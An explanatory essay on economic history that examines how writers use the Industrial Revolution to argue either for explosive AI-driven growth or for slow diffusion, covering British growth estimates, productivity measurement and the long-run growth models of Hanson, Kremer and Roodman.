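# The Industrial Revolution in arguments about AI: faster growth, slow diffusion and selective use of history

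## How the Industrial Revolution is used to predict the effects of AI

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand to machine production that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and later spread to much of the world. Economic historians treat it as the start of modern growth because average incomes had risen little over the preceding centuries but kept rising afterwards in the countries that industrialised. People often use it to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy, and they reach two different conclusions.

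*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a scenario about a fictional AI company, predicts that AI systems better than humans will change the world within ten years, with an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) asks whether widespread automation by AI could make economies grow about ten times faster, and names the Industrial Revolution as the precedent. In its simplest form, the argument is that growth rates rose enormously once, when machines took over much of the heavy and repetitive work, and could do so again if AI takes over most of the remaining work.

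Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, also expect a large change, but over decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and classes both electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, by which it does not mean minor. It argues separately that adoption was slow and uncertain in past technological revolutions and will be again. In its simplest form, this argument is that electric motors worked long before factories made good use of them, because owners first had to reorganise production. On this view, firms must also reorganise to use AI well, so its economic effects will take decades too.

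### The accusation of selective use

Each side faces the accusation that it uses half of the historical record and sets the other half aside.

Critics accuse people who expect explosive growth (usually defined as world output growing 30% a year or more, about ten times today's rate) of citing the rise in growth rates from the Industrial Revolution while leaving out how long it took. The economist Tyler Cowen comes close to this criticism in *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), which responds to a forecast that AI would lift American growth from 2–3% a year to over 20% within ten years. Cowen replied that people fifty years after 1870 lived in an entirely different world, with electricity and fast travel, yet he knew of no extreme growth figures for the years in between.

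Narayanan and Kapoor face the opposite accusation, that they cite the slow spread of past technologies but leave out the much faster economic growth it led to. Again, the published objections come close to this accusation but don't quite make it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the same dispute, argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects to a comparison with the internet, because Narayanan expects AI to automate a broad and growing share of human work, which the internet did not do.

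Objections like these are about what follows from the evidence. The accusation of selective use is stronger, because it is about which evidence an author includes. It fails if the author did discuss the half of the record that was supposedly ignored, or if that half has no bearing on the author's conclusion. Testing the accusation requires reading what the author wrote and knowing what happened, and when.

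### Two industrial revolutions

Historians usually distinguish at least two industrial revolutions. In the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 to 1840, British industry mechanised with cotton machinery, coal and steam. The Second, from about 1870 to 1914, was based on electricity, steel, chemicals and the internal combustion engine, though the electrification of factories continued into the 1920s.

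Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of a mine. It burned so much coal that it was worth using mainly at coal mines, where coal was cheap. In 1769 James Watt patented a design that used much less coal, and in the 1780s he adapted his engine to turn wheels, so that it could drive machinery as well as pumps.

Cotton production changed in the same decades. The spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine of the 1760s, let one worker spin many threads at once. According to Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), yarn then became cheaper, people bought more cloth, and hand weavers earned more until power looms took their work away. Steam railways came late in the period, with the Stockton and Darlington line opening in 1825 and the Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. Kishtainy also cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's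 productivity gains came only after 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's engine.

The standard account of electricity's slow start comes from David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. David looked to electric power for a precedent that might explain why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly while computers and other new devices were appearing everywhere. He dates the incandescent lamp of Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan to 1879 and the first central power stations to 1881; Edison's Pearl Street station in New York began to serve customers in 1882. Factories were slow to adopt electric power. According to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, many owners at first replaced only the steam engine and kept the central drive system it had powered. In the 1920s factories began to adopt "unit drive", with a separate motor for each machine.

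Economists call steam and electricity general-purpose technologies. Such a technology has uses in many industries, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions. Kishtainy contrasts this with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive.

Arguments that AI will speed up growth mostly cite the First Industrial Revolution, while arguments that it will spread slowly mostly cite electricity, which belongs to the Second. Discover's *AI will drive explosive growth in the global economy* credits the steam engine and the spinning jenny with speeding up growth tenfold, and lists electricity among the inventions that mattered but had more modest effects. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies information technology, told Krugman that companies began to install electric motors in the 1880s but saw big productivity gains only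 30 or 40 years later.

There are exceptions. Kishtainy uses steam to argue for patience. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody at the start of the First Industrial Revolution could usefully have tried to predict electricity or computers, a passage they repeat in their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, took this as a hint about timing. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it guesses that the two have in mind a wait of 50 to 100 years, roughly the gap between industrialisation and electrification.

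Writers disagree about AI partly because they reason from different periods. The growth rate eventually rose for good after the First Industrial Revolution, but it did not after electrification in America. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. That period includes electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer, and Jones observes that apparently none of these changed the country's long-run growth rate (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

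Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed the whole series of inventions, including electricity, just to keep growing at 2% a year. Steady growth therefore does not show that electricity had little effect.

### A higher level and a higher rate

A technology can make an economy richer without permanently raising its growth rate. In an economy with an output of 100 that grows by 2% a year, one new technology might add a total of 10% to output over five years, after which growth returns to 2%. Another might raise the growth rate to 4% and keep it there.

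| Year | 2% growth throughout | One-time gain of 10%, spread over the first five years | 4% growth from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 121 | 122 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 148 |
| 35 | 200 | 220 | 395 |

If two economies both grow by about 4% a year for five years, one because of a one-time gain in the level of output and the other because its growth rate has permanently risen, output figures from those years cannot show which is which. By year 35, the first is a tenth richer than it would have been without the change, and the second is almost twice as rich. A few good years, in the 1920s or the 2020s, therefore cannot show whether growth has changed for good.

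Economists and AI researchers often talk about different columns of this table. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites economists' estimates that AI will leave output 4% higher by 2040, which is a claim about the level. The same estimates place a detectable growth explosion, which is a claim about the rate, after 2100. Jones also has an illustrative calculation about the level, reported by Conversable Economist, in which total output would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour. Spread over twenty years, that would add a little under one percentage point to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards.

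A growth rate is easier to grasp as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. When growth is slow, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good approximation. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year and in about 23 years at 3%, which is roughly the recent pace of the world economy. With explosive growth of 30% a year, the world economy would double in about 2.6 years, less time than it takes to build many power stations.

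A growth regime is a long period in which an economy's average growth rate stays within a stable range, and a growth break is a lasting move from one regime to another. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, describes a reading of history as a series of such phases: very slow growth before agriculture, somewhat faster growth from about 10,000 years ago, and by far the fastest growth in the last 200 years or so. Another reading is that history is one long acceleration with no sharp boundaries. On either reading, a one-time gain from AI, however large, would not be enough to support the growth argument.

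### Productivity and diffusion

Output can grow because people put more into production or because they get more out of what they put in. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour, capital and land combined, measures the second. If output grows by 3% and the combined inputs by 2%, TFP has grown by about 1%. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the growth of inputs from the growth of output, which is why David writes of the growth accountants' "residual". TFP is one of the main measures historians use to estimate how much steam or electricity contributed to growth in a given decade.

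Total factor productivity (TFP) would be a poor measure of some of the explosive growth Erdil and Besiroglu discuss. One of the three drivers they identify is a rapidly expanding AI workforce. If AI systems count as extra workers, output could rise steeply while TFP did not change.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the reorganisation people need to carry out before they can use it well, so it covers more than access or first use. Narayanan and Kapoor insist on this in their guide. A company can release a new AI feature to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but they call that deployment, not diffusion. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, divides their account into four steps. Researchers invent a method, developers build products on it, people and firms choose to use the products, and then firms and governments change their procedures,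 structures and laws to suit. Newman calls only the last step diffusion, but the definition used here also includes the third.

Adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use by a particular firm, industry or country. Diffusion can be slow even when this lag is short. For example, a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor had adopted electricity but gained little from it.

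### Reasoning from one case to another

Both arguments are arguments from analogy, which reason from a known case (the source), here the Industrial Revolution, to a less known one (the target), here AI. Someone making such an argument identifies what caused a feature of the source, such as the long delay between a working machine and a rise in productivity, finds the same cause in the target, and concludes that the target will probably have the feature too. General similarity adds little support, since any two technologies are alike in many ways. A relevant difference, meaning one that affects the cause of the feature, can defeat the argument.

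AI needs far less new equipment on the user's premises than an electrified factory did, but whether this difference matters depends on why factories were slow to electrify. David, in a passage that Faster, Please! quotes, says it was unprofitable for owners to replace serviceable plants built for water and steam. If that was the main cause, the difference matters, because most offices can reach an AI system through the computers they already own. Jason Crawford, in Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, stresses that owners had to redesign the whole factory around many small motors before they gained much from electricity. If the redesign was the main cause, easy access to AI removes little of the delay, since firms still have to rearrange their work.

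The growth argument also depends on whether AI shares the cause of the earlier change, and the cause of a growth break is harder to identify than the cause of a delay. The cause may be a change in how people invent. Kishtainy writes that industrial revolutions bring a new method of invention, and that AI is such a method. If new methods of invention raised growth in the past, AI shares the cause. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Jones objects that many technologies of the last 150 years, such as better scientific instruments, also automated part of research, yet the American growth rate stayed the same. The strength of this objection depends on whether AI will do part of a researcher's job, as the instruments did, or nearly all of it. Jones still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would speed up growth.

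## How much and how fast growth changed in the Industrial Revolution

No government office measured the output of eighteenth-century Britain, so every growth rate for the Industrial Revolution is a later reconstruction. Economic historians have revised these estimates several times since the 1960s, mostly making the acceleration look more gradual. The estimates cover three measures that are easy to confuse: total output, output per head and productivity. Total output can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more, while output per head adjusts for population. Productivity here means TFP, although some estimates leave land out of the inputs.

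### The first estimates and why historians lowered them

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British national income going back to the late seventeenth century. The economic historian Charles Feinstein used them in 1981 to estimate that total output grew 1.1% a year between 1761 and 1800 and 2.7% a year between 1801 and 1830, while productivity growth rose from 0.2% to 1.3% a year. These estimates fit the economist W. W. Rostow's account of the Industrial Revolution as a "take-off", in which investment and growth rose sharply within a short time.

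Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, attributes much of the overestimate to the price index. Deane and Cole knew money incomes for certain benchmark years and had to remove price changes to find the growth of real output. If money incomes are flat and true prices fall by 1% a year, real output grows by 1% a year, but an index that falls by 2% a year doubles the estimated rate. Their method for agriculture was also weak. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, explain that Deane and Cole assumed corn consumption per person stayed constant, although incomes and the relative price of corn were both changing.

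Walther Hoffmann's standard index of industrial output had a different fault. Its series covered only 56% of industry, and Hoffmann scaled all of them up to stand for the whole. This nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which were growing far faster than the rest. If cotton and iron made up 10% of industry and grew by 8% a year while everything else grew by 1%, industry as a whole would grow by 1.7% a year. Hoffmann's scaling would raise their weight to about 18% and the measured growth rate to 2.25%.

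Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley found this problem independently in the 1980s and scaled up only the slower industries. Their 1992 joint estimates put total output growth at 1.38% a year between 1780 and 1801 and 1.90% between 1801 and 1830, well below the older estimate of 2.7%.

Later checks have mostly supported Crafts and Harley's estimates of slow growth. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* uses separate evidence on wages, rents and returns to capital. The incomes of workers, landowners and owners of capital add up to the value of output, so if wages, rents and returns to capital rise on average in real terms, each unit of input must be producing more. This method also shows slow productivity growth between 1770 and 1860, with a modest acceleration after 1800. Crafts revisited the question in 2014, after historians had found that Britain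 already had far more industrial workers in the mid-eighteenth century than he and Harley had assumed. Output per industrial worker must therefore have grown faster than they thought, but he judged that their account of the whole economy was still basically right.

### Total output rose long before output per head

Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors replaced the benchmark years with annual national accounts, published as a book in 2015, that cover England from 1270 and Great Britain from 1700. The 2010 paper by Broadberry and van Leeuwen, a forerunner of the book, describes the method for the years after 1700. They multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, using farm accounts and the inventories that officials drew up when people died, and then subtracted seed and animal feed. They counted animals and estimated the meat, milk and wool from each. For industry and most services,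 they used records such as those of taxed goods, imports and shipping.

The table gives their growth rates for total output, population and output per head. The productivity figures come from Crafts (2019), which uses 1800 instead of 1801 as an end year.

| Period | Total output (% a year) | Population (% a year) | Output per head (% a year) | Productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
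| 1760–1780 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1870 | 2.40 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 0.46 to 1856, then 1.34 to 1873 |

Between 1760 and 1830 Britain's total output rose to about 2.6 times its starting level, but its population more than doubled, so output per head rose by only about a quarter. Before 1830 the Industrial Revolution mainly allowed Britain to support far more people at a slightly higher standard of living. Earlier in the eighteenth century, population growth above about 0.5% a year had put significant downward pressure on real wages, according to Crafts (2014) in *Industrialization*.

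These figures are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. Broadberry and van Leeuwen put growth per head between 1801 and 1830 at 0.25% a year when they compare single years, but at 0.42% with ten-year averages. They also assume that domestic and personal services grew in line with population, which rules out any growth per head in that part of the economy. Productivity is even harder to measure because it depends on how long people worked. Crafts calls estimates of hours worked "not very reliable", and one rival set would mean that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800. In his 2014 overview, which counts land as an input, he had put productivity growth at 0.4% a year from 1760 to 1830, about twice the rates in the table. Both that figure and the table's rates are far below the old estimate of 1.3% for 1801–1830.

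Britain had a burst of growth in the late seventeenth century, followed by more than a century of slower growth before the lasting rise. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, extended the 2015 accounts to 1913 and fitted straight trend lines whose slope could change at certain dates. They found that output per head grew by 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from 1663 to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03% after that.

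Crafts and Mills also found that the Black Death, which reached England in 1348, raised output per head by about 40% because far fewer people shared the same land. This was a one-time gain, since the growth rate was 0.03% a year both before and after. A rise in output per head caused by a fall in population can easily be mistaken for progress.

### Why wages mislead when population changes

Wages are among the best-recorded figures for the centuries before 1800, but they may rise only because workers have become scarce. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) separates the effects of population and productivity on wages in England from 1250 to 1870.

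Their starting point is the relation between wages and the number of workers when land is fixed. Extra workers have to farm poorer land or work the same land more intensively, so each adds less than the one before, and wages fall. In logarithms, which turn percentage changes into sums, the relation is:

wage = constant + productivity − α × number of workers

The parameter α (alpha) is the percentage by which wages fall when the workforce grows by 1% and productivity stays the same. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate it at 0.70 using the Black Death, which changed the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because landowners were then trying to hold wages down by law.

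Given α, they can work out productivity from wages and population. If the population grows by 10% and productivity does not change, wages should fall by about 7%. If wages stay level, productivity must have risen by about 7%.

By this reasoning, England made no progress between 1300 and 1630. Wages rose a great deal after the Black Death but fell again as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. During the seventeenth century wages began to exceed the level that the old relation between wages and population would predict, so productivity was growing. Productivity also rose between 1730 and 1800, but wages fell slightly because the population was growing fast. Economists call this episode "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who blamed stagnant wages on capitalists taking the gains.

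In this simplest version, productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and 19% a decade afterwards. Adding capital to the model lowers the last two figures to 3% and 16%, since some of the growth came from extra buildings and equipment. Growth appears to jump sharply after 1810 in both versions, but both assume that land was as important to production in 1860 as in 1300.

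### How land rents change the estimate

Before steam, people got energy largely from working animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which needed land for food, fodder or trees. Coal needed very little, so an economy that ran on it could add workers and machines without running short of land so quickly. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce figures showing that coal use in England and Wales rose from 84 petajoules in 1700 to 1,689 in 1850, while energy from firewood fell from about 22 to 2.

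Bouscasse and colleagues use land rents to measure how land's weight in production changed. In their model, each input's weight is the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1%, and landowners receive a share of income equal to land's weight. If that weight had stayed the same, total rents would have risen in step with output. After 1760, population and capital grew very fast but rents rose only modestly, so land's weight must have fallen. They estimate that it fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860, while the weights of capital and labour each rose from 0.23 to about 0.35.

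A fall in land's weight raises growth even if productivity does not change. Suppose capital and labour both grow by 2% a year while land stays fixed. Output grows by about 0.9% a year with the old weights (0.46 × 2) and about 1.4% with the weights of 1860 (0.71 × 2). Output per worker falls in both cases, but by 0.6% a year instead of 1.1%. Much less productivity growth is therefore needed to keep wages from falling.

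Once land's weight can change, the estimates of productivity growth are much lower:

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% a decade | 4% a decade | 19% a decade |
| With capital, fixed weights | 0% a decade | 3% a decade | 16% a decade |
| With capital, land's weight falling after 1760 | 0% a decade | 2% a decade | 5% a decade |

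Productivity growth accelerates by 13 percentage points a decade with fixed weights, but by only 3 when land's weight falls. About three-quarters of the apparent acceleration in productivity growth (10 points out of 13) therefore came from the economy's escape from its dependence on land. This fraction does not apply to the rise in total output, part of which came from extra people and capital.

The model of Bouscasse and colleagues attributes the growth to the removal of one bottleneck, land, rather than to better use of all inputs. This does not mean that technology mattered less. Coal and the steam engine made land less important, and Bouscasse and colleagues accept that one could count the whole change as productivity. Crafts (2004) makes a similar point about capital in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*. He found that technology accounted for the entire acceleration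 in output per worker once he included the improvements built into new machines.

Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of when growth first accelerated is uncertain. In the simplest version of their model, there is a 60% probability that the acceleration came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. The most likely date is 1600 in both the simplest and the fuller versions. They set the date of the second acceleration at 1810 in advance, to represent the Industrial Revolution, so their results cannot show that growth changed suddenly in that year.

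The size of the second acceleration is also uncertain, since the 95% ranges for the earlier period (1% to 4% a decade) and the later one (3% to 8%) overlap. The estimates also changed as the authors revised their work. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) gives 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810, and the 2023 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues gives 3% between 1600 and 1760.

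Another problem is that the model keeps land's weight constant until 1760, partly because the capital figures begin in that year. But coal's share of energy had already risen from a tenth in 1560 to about half in 1700 and 61% in 1750. Coal was easing the shortage of land well before the model allows for it, so some of the 2% growth a decade between 1600 and 1800 may come from the same source as the later acceleration.

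The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates from the prices of labour, land and capital that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. But Bouscasse and colleagues put it 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the gap to an error in Clark's 2010 series that created a false drop of about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. Clark corrected the error in 2016. The rest of the gap comes from different input prices and weights.

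### Growth in the world as a whole

Arguments about AI often use world growth rates, most of which go back to the economist Angus Maddison. In *The World Economy* (2001) he estimated that world output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.9% between 1820 and 1870, 2.1% between 1870 and 1913 and 4.9% between 1950 and 1973. Output per head grew by roughly 0.05%, 0.5%, 1.3% and 2.9% a year in the same periods. Colleagues have continued his work as the Maddison Project and revised many of the national figures.

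World growth rose later than British growth because industrialisation began in one small country. Between 1800 and 1850, output per head rose from about $2,080 to $3,000 in Britain (in 1990 international dollars) and fell from about $640 to $600 in China (Crafts 2014). In 1750 Britain made 1.9% of the world's industrial goods and China 32.8%. Even rapid growth in Britain could hardly move the world average until other countries industrialised too.

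The world figures before 1800 are much weaker than the British ones. Britain has had a census since 1801, and historians have used parish registers to reconstruct England's population back to 1540. For much of Asia and Africa, Maddison had little evidence on output and filled the gaps with assumptions about how close people lived to subsistence. Errors in these estimates matter because growth was so slow. If his figure for world output per head in 1500 were wrong by 20%, average annual growth to 1820 would change by about 0.06 percentage points, more than the 0.05% he estimated.

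In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer instead inferred growth from estimates of the world's population, reasoning that before modern times better technology led mainly to more people. In his data, the world's population grew by 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues multiply this by their α of 0.70 to get productivity growth of 0.4% a decade. That is well within the margin of error of their own estimate of zero for England, so the evidence is consistent with either complete stagnation or extremely slow progress.

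### How large the rise was and how long it took

The rise in growth can be summarized by the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one and the number of years between the two periods. Both depend heavily on the choice of data series.

| Series | Earlier growth (% a year) | Later growth (% a year) | Growth multiplied by | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, total output | 0.63 (1700–1760) | 2.40 (1830–1870) | 3.8 | 70 |
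| Britain, output per head | 0.31 (1700–1760) | 1.22 (1830–1870) | 3.9 | 70 |
| Britain, productivity | 0.15 (1700–1760) | 1.34 (1856–1873) | 9 | 96 |
| England, then Britain, output per head | 0.03 (1270–1663) | 1.03 (1822–1913) | 34 | 159 |
| World, total output | 0.3 (1500–1820) | 2.1 (1870–1913) | 7 | 50 |
| World, total output, to the post-war boom | 0.3 (1500–1820) | 4.9 (1950–1973) | about 15 | 130 |
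| World, output per head | 0.05 (1500–1820) | 1.3 (1870–1913) | 26 | 50 |

The largest multiples come from dividing by growth rates close to zero. Crafts and Mills give a 95% range of 0.00% to 0.06% for growth per head before 1663. At the top of that range the factor of 34 falls to 17, and at the bottom it is undefined. The factor of 26 for the world has the same weakness. Comparisons of British growth since 1700 are more reliable. Total output and output per head both grew about four times as fast after 1830 as before 1760, well short of the tenfold speed-up that Discover credits to the steam engine and the spinning jenny. Growth in world output shows a tenfold speed-up only if the comparison runs well into the twentieth century.

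The number of years is also rough, because it depends on where historians divide their periods. Maddison's figures skip from 1700 to 1820, so the 50 years for the world is little guide to when growth began to rise. The old Deane and Cole figures put most of the British acceleration around 1800, within a single generation, while the newer figures spread it over two or three.

Britain had a growth break, because its growth rate rose and stayed higher. Even after the fastest phase was over, between 1873 and 1913, total output grew by 1.86% a year, about three times the rate of 1700–1760. Trend growth in output per head was also clearly higher after 1822 (95% range 0.97% to 1.09%) than in the previous century (0.21% to 0.33%). These ranges are narrow partly because Crafts and Mills assume that growth followed straight lines between a few dates, which they chose by eye and then checked against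 nearby ones. When they used a smoothing method without fixed dates, the margins of error became so wide that no two periods differed significantly.

Growth changed too gradually for "break" to be a good description. For total British output, Crafts and Mills prefer a trend in which growth rises gradually to a peak of about 2.3% a year in 1857, almost a century after the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution. The word fits world growth even less well, because world growth did not move from one stable rate to another. It rose from one period to the next until 1913, slowed between the world wars, and reached its highest rate only after 1950.

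## From past acceleration to forecasts of explosive growth

British growth roughly quadrupled over two or three generations, and world output has never averaged much more than 5% growth a year over any long period. Someone who expects 30% a year has to explain why growth would rise again, and by so much. Robin Hanson extrapolated from a pattern of sudden past jumps in growth. Michael Kremer and David Roodman modelled a feedback between population and ideas, which AI might restart. A more recent argument compares human labour today with farmland before 1800.

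### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divided human history into a few "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started with a series of world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population estimates. He extended it back two million years, to a time when genetic evidence suggests there were about ten thousand humans. He found that three exponential curves, which he called hunting, farming and industry, were enough to reproduce the series. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains.

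The table gives his preferred version, from a revision of May 2000.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings while it lasted | Halvings of the previous doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | 7.2 |

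The date for industry looks odd because Hanson let neighbouring growth modes overlap. In his model, the change from hunting to farming is sharp because they competed for the same land, while the change to industry is slow because farming and industry complemented each other. He took the economy of 2000 to be doubling about every 15 years, so it had not yet reached the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years.

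Hanson then assumed that the next change would resemble the earlier ones. Each mode's doubling time had been roughly 150 to 250 times shorter than the one before. He applied the same reductions to the latest doubling time, 6.3 years, and got estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next one. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow more than 60 millionfold in a year.

His dates for the change are much less definite. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the change should have come by 1996. If it lasts for as many as brain growth did, the change should come in 2072.

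There are only three past ratios to extrapolate from, and one of them compares human economies with animal brains. Hanson checked his method by fitting it to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. A version that added four exponential curves forecast 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred version forecast only 22-fold. The preferred version has also done badly since 2000. It implied that the world economy would by now be moving towards a six-year doubling time, but the economy is doubling about every 23 years. In the final version of the paper, dated December 2000, Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century.

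Hanson presented the argument to a wider readership in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that the economy doubles every 15 years and that the next growth mode would be 60 to 250 times faster, with a doubling time between a week and a month. These numbers are inconsistent, because dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three months to three weeks. The range of a week to a month roughly follows from the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier paper.

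The pattern of past growth modes does not show what would cause a new one, so Hanson argued for a cause separately. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up a small part of a rich economy, so improving any one of them has a limited effect. Wages make up about two-thirds of income. He concluded that only something able to replace or greatly improve human labour could change the growth rate of the whole economy, and that machines with human-level minds would do so. Factories could make such machines far faster than people can raise and educate children. But Hanson estimated that this advantage would "double or quadruple" growth rates, far less than 60-fold. The rest would have to come from the falling cost of computers and faster innovation in computing.

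### The feedback between people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered a mechanism by which growth would speed up without any sudden change. The model starts with output, Y, which depends on technology, A, on land, T, and on the number of people, L:

Y = A · T^α · L^(1−α)

Here α is land's weight in production, the same parameter that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated at 0.70 from the Black Death. Land is fixed, so one can set T to 1 and divide by L to get output per person:

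Y / L = A / L^α

The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When people have more than they need to subsist, more of their children survive, and the population grows until income per person falls back to the subsistence level. L^α must therefore rise in proportion to A, so a 1% improvement in technology supports 1/α per cent more people, or about 1.4% more if α is 0.70.

The last assumption is about where technology comes from. A field can feed only so many people, but any number of people can use the same idea at once. Twice as many people will have about twice as many ideas, and everyone benefits from all of them. So the growth rate of A is proportional to L, say g · L. Putting this together with the previous step gives:

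growth rate of population = (g / α) · L

Under these assumptions, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Total output grows at the same rate as the population, since income per person does not change.

A population growing by 0.1% a year would take about 700 years to double if the rate stayed constant. In this model it takes 500 years, because the growth rate rises. The next doubling takes 250 years and the one after that 125, so the population follows a curve called a hyperbola and would become infinite after 1,000 years.

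Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population reaching back a million years and found that it held over most of history. He also ran a test that did not depend on that long time series, comparing societies that had no contact with one another. Those that began with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for a link between population size and new ideas, although there are few such societies and the larger ones also had more land and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

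David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, worked with a more general version of the equation. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, wrote it roughly as:

growth rate = s · Y^B

If B is 0, the growth rate is constant. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer's model is the case where B is 1, and his estimate from population data was 1.22. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from output since 10,000 BC, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate rises by about 46% every time output doubles.

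Roodman also allowed for chance, whereas earlier authors had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data. In his model a random shock, such as an epidemic, can push output off its path at any moment and change all later growth. Most of the historical figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. In its projections from 2019, output explodes in 2047 in the median case, and the probability that it never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

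A number like that reflects the model much more than the world. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. Roodman did not take infinity literally, but read the result as a sign that growth may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output might either rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

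Roodman's curve already predicts faster growth than the world economy has had. Without the random shocks, an explosion in 2047 with B at 0.55 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. By his account, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year, and growth has not sped up since.

### One smooth acceleration or several jumps

Hanson's and Roodman's models both lead to explosive growth, but they describe the past differently. In Hanson's, the growth rate was constant for thousands of years and then jumped. When he fitted a single hyperbola to his data, it had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred model, and it went to infinity in 2004. Roodman's model shows one long acceleration. He plots output against the time remaining until 2050, with both on logarithmic scales, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as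 "gentle undulations" around a straight line.

Hanson treats the Industrial Revolution as a break in the growth rate and expects steady growth between breaks, like that of the last century. Roodman treats it as part of a curve that was already bending upwards, which makes the steady growth since 1900 surprising. The two accounts can't be counted as separate evidence for a coming explosion, because they explain the same record in incompatible ways.

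Some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because a feedback model can also produce a long quiet period followed by a sudden burst. In one simulation, Roodman started population at 1 and technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 each. The economy barely changed for a long time and then exploded around 1800. When he started the last three at 0.03107 instead, the economy ended in permanent poverty. Because he chose the higher number to make the explosion come at about the right date, the simulation shows only that such a history is possible.

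In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) accepted that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thought a one-off transition fits the record at least as well. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

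The output figures are no more reliable, because De Long calculated them from population by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income. Hanson and Roodman therefore fitted their rival curves to much the same guesses.

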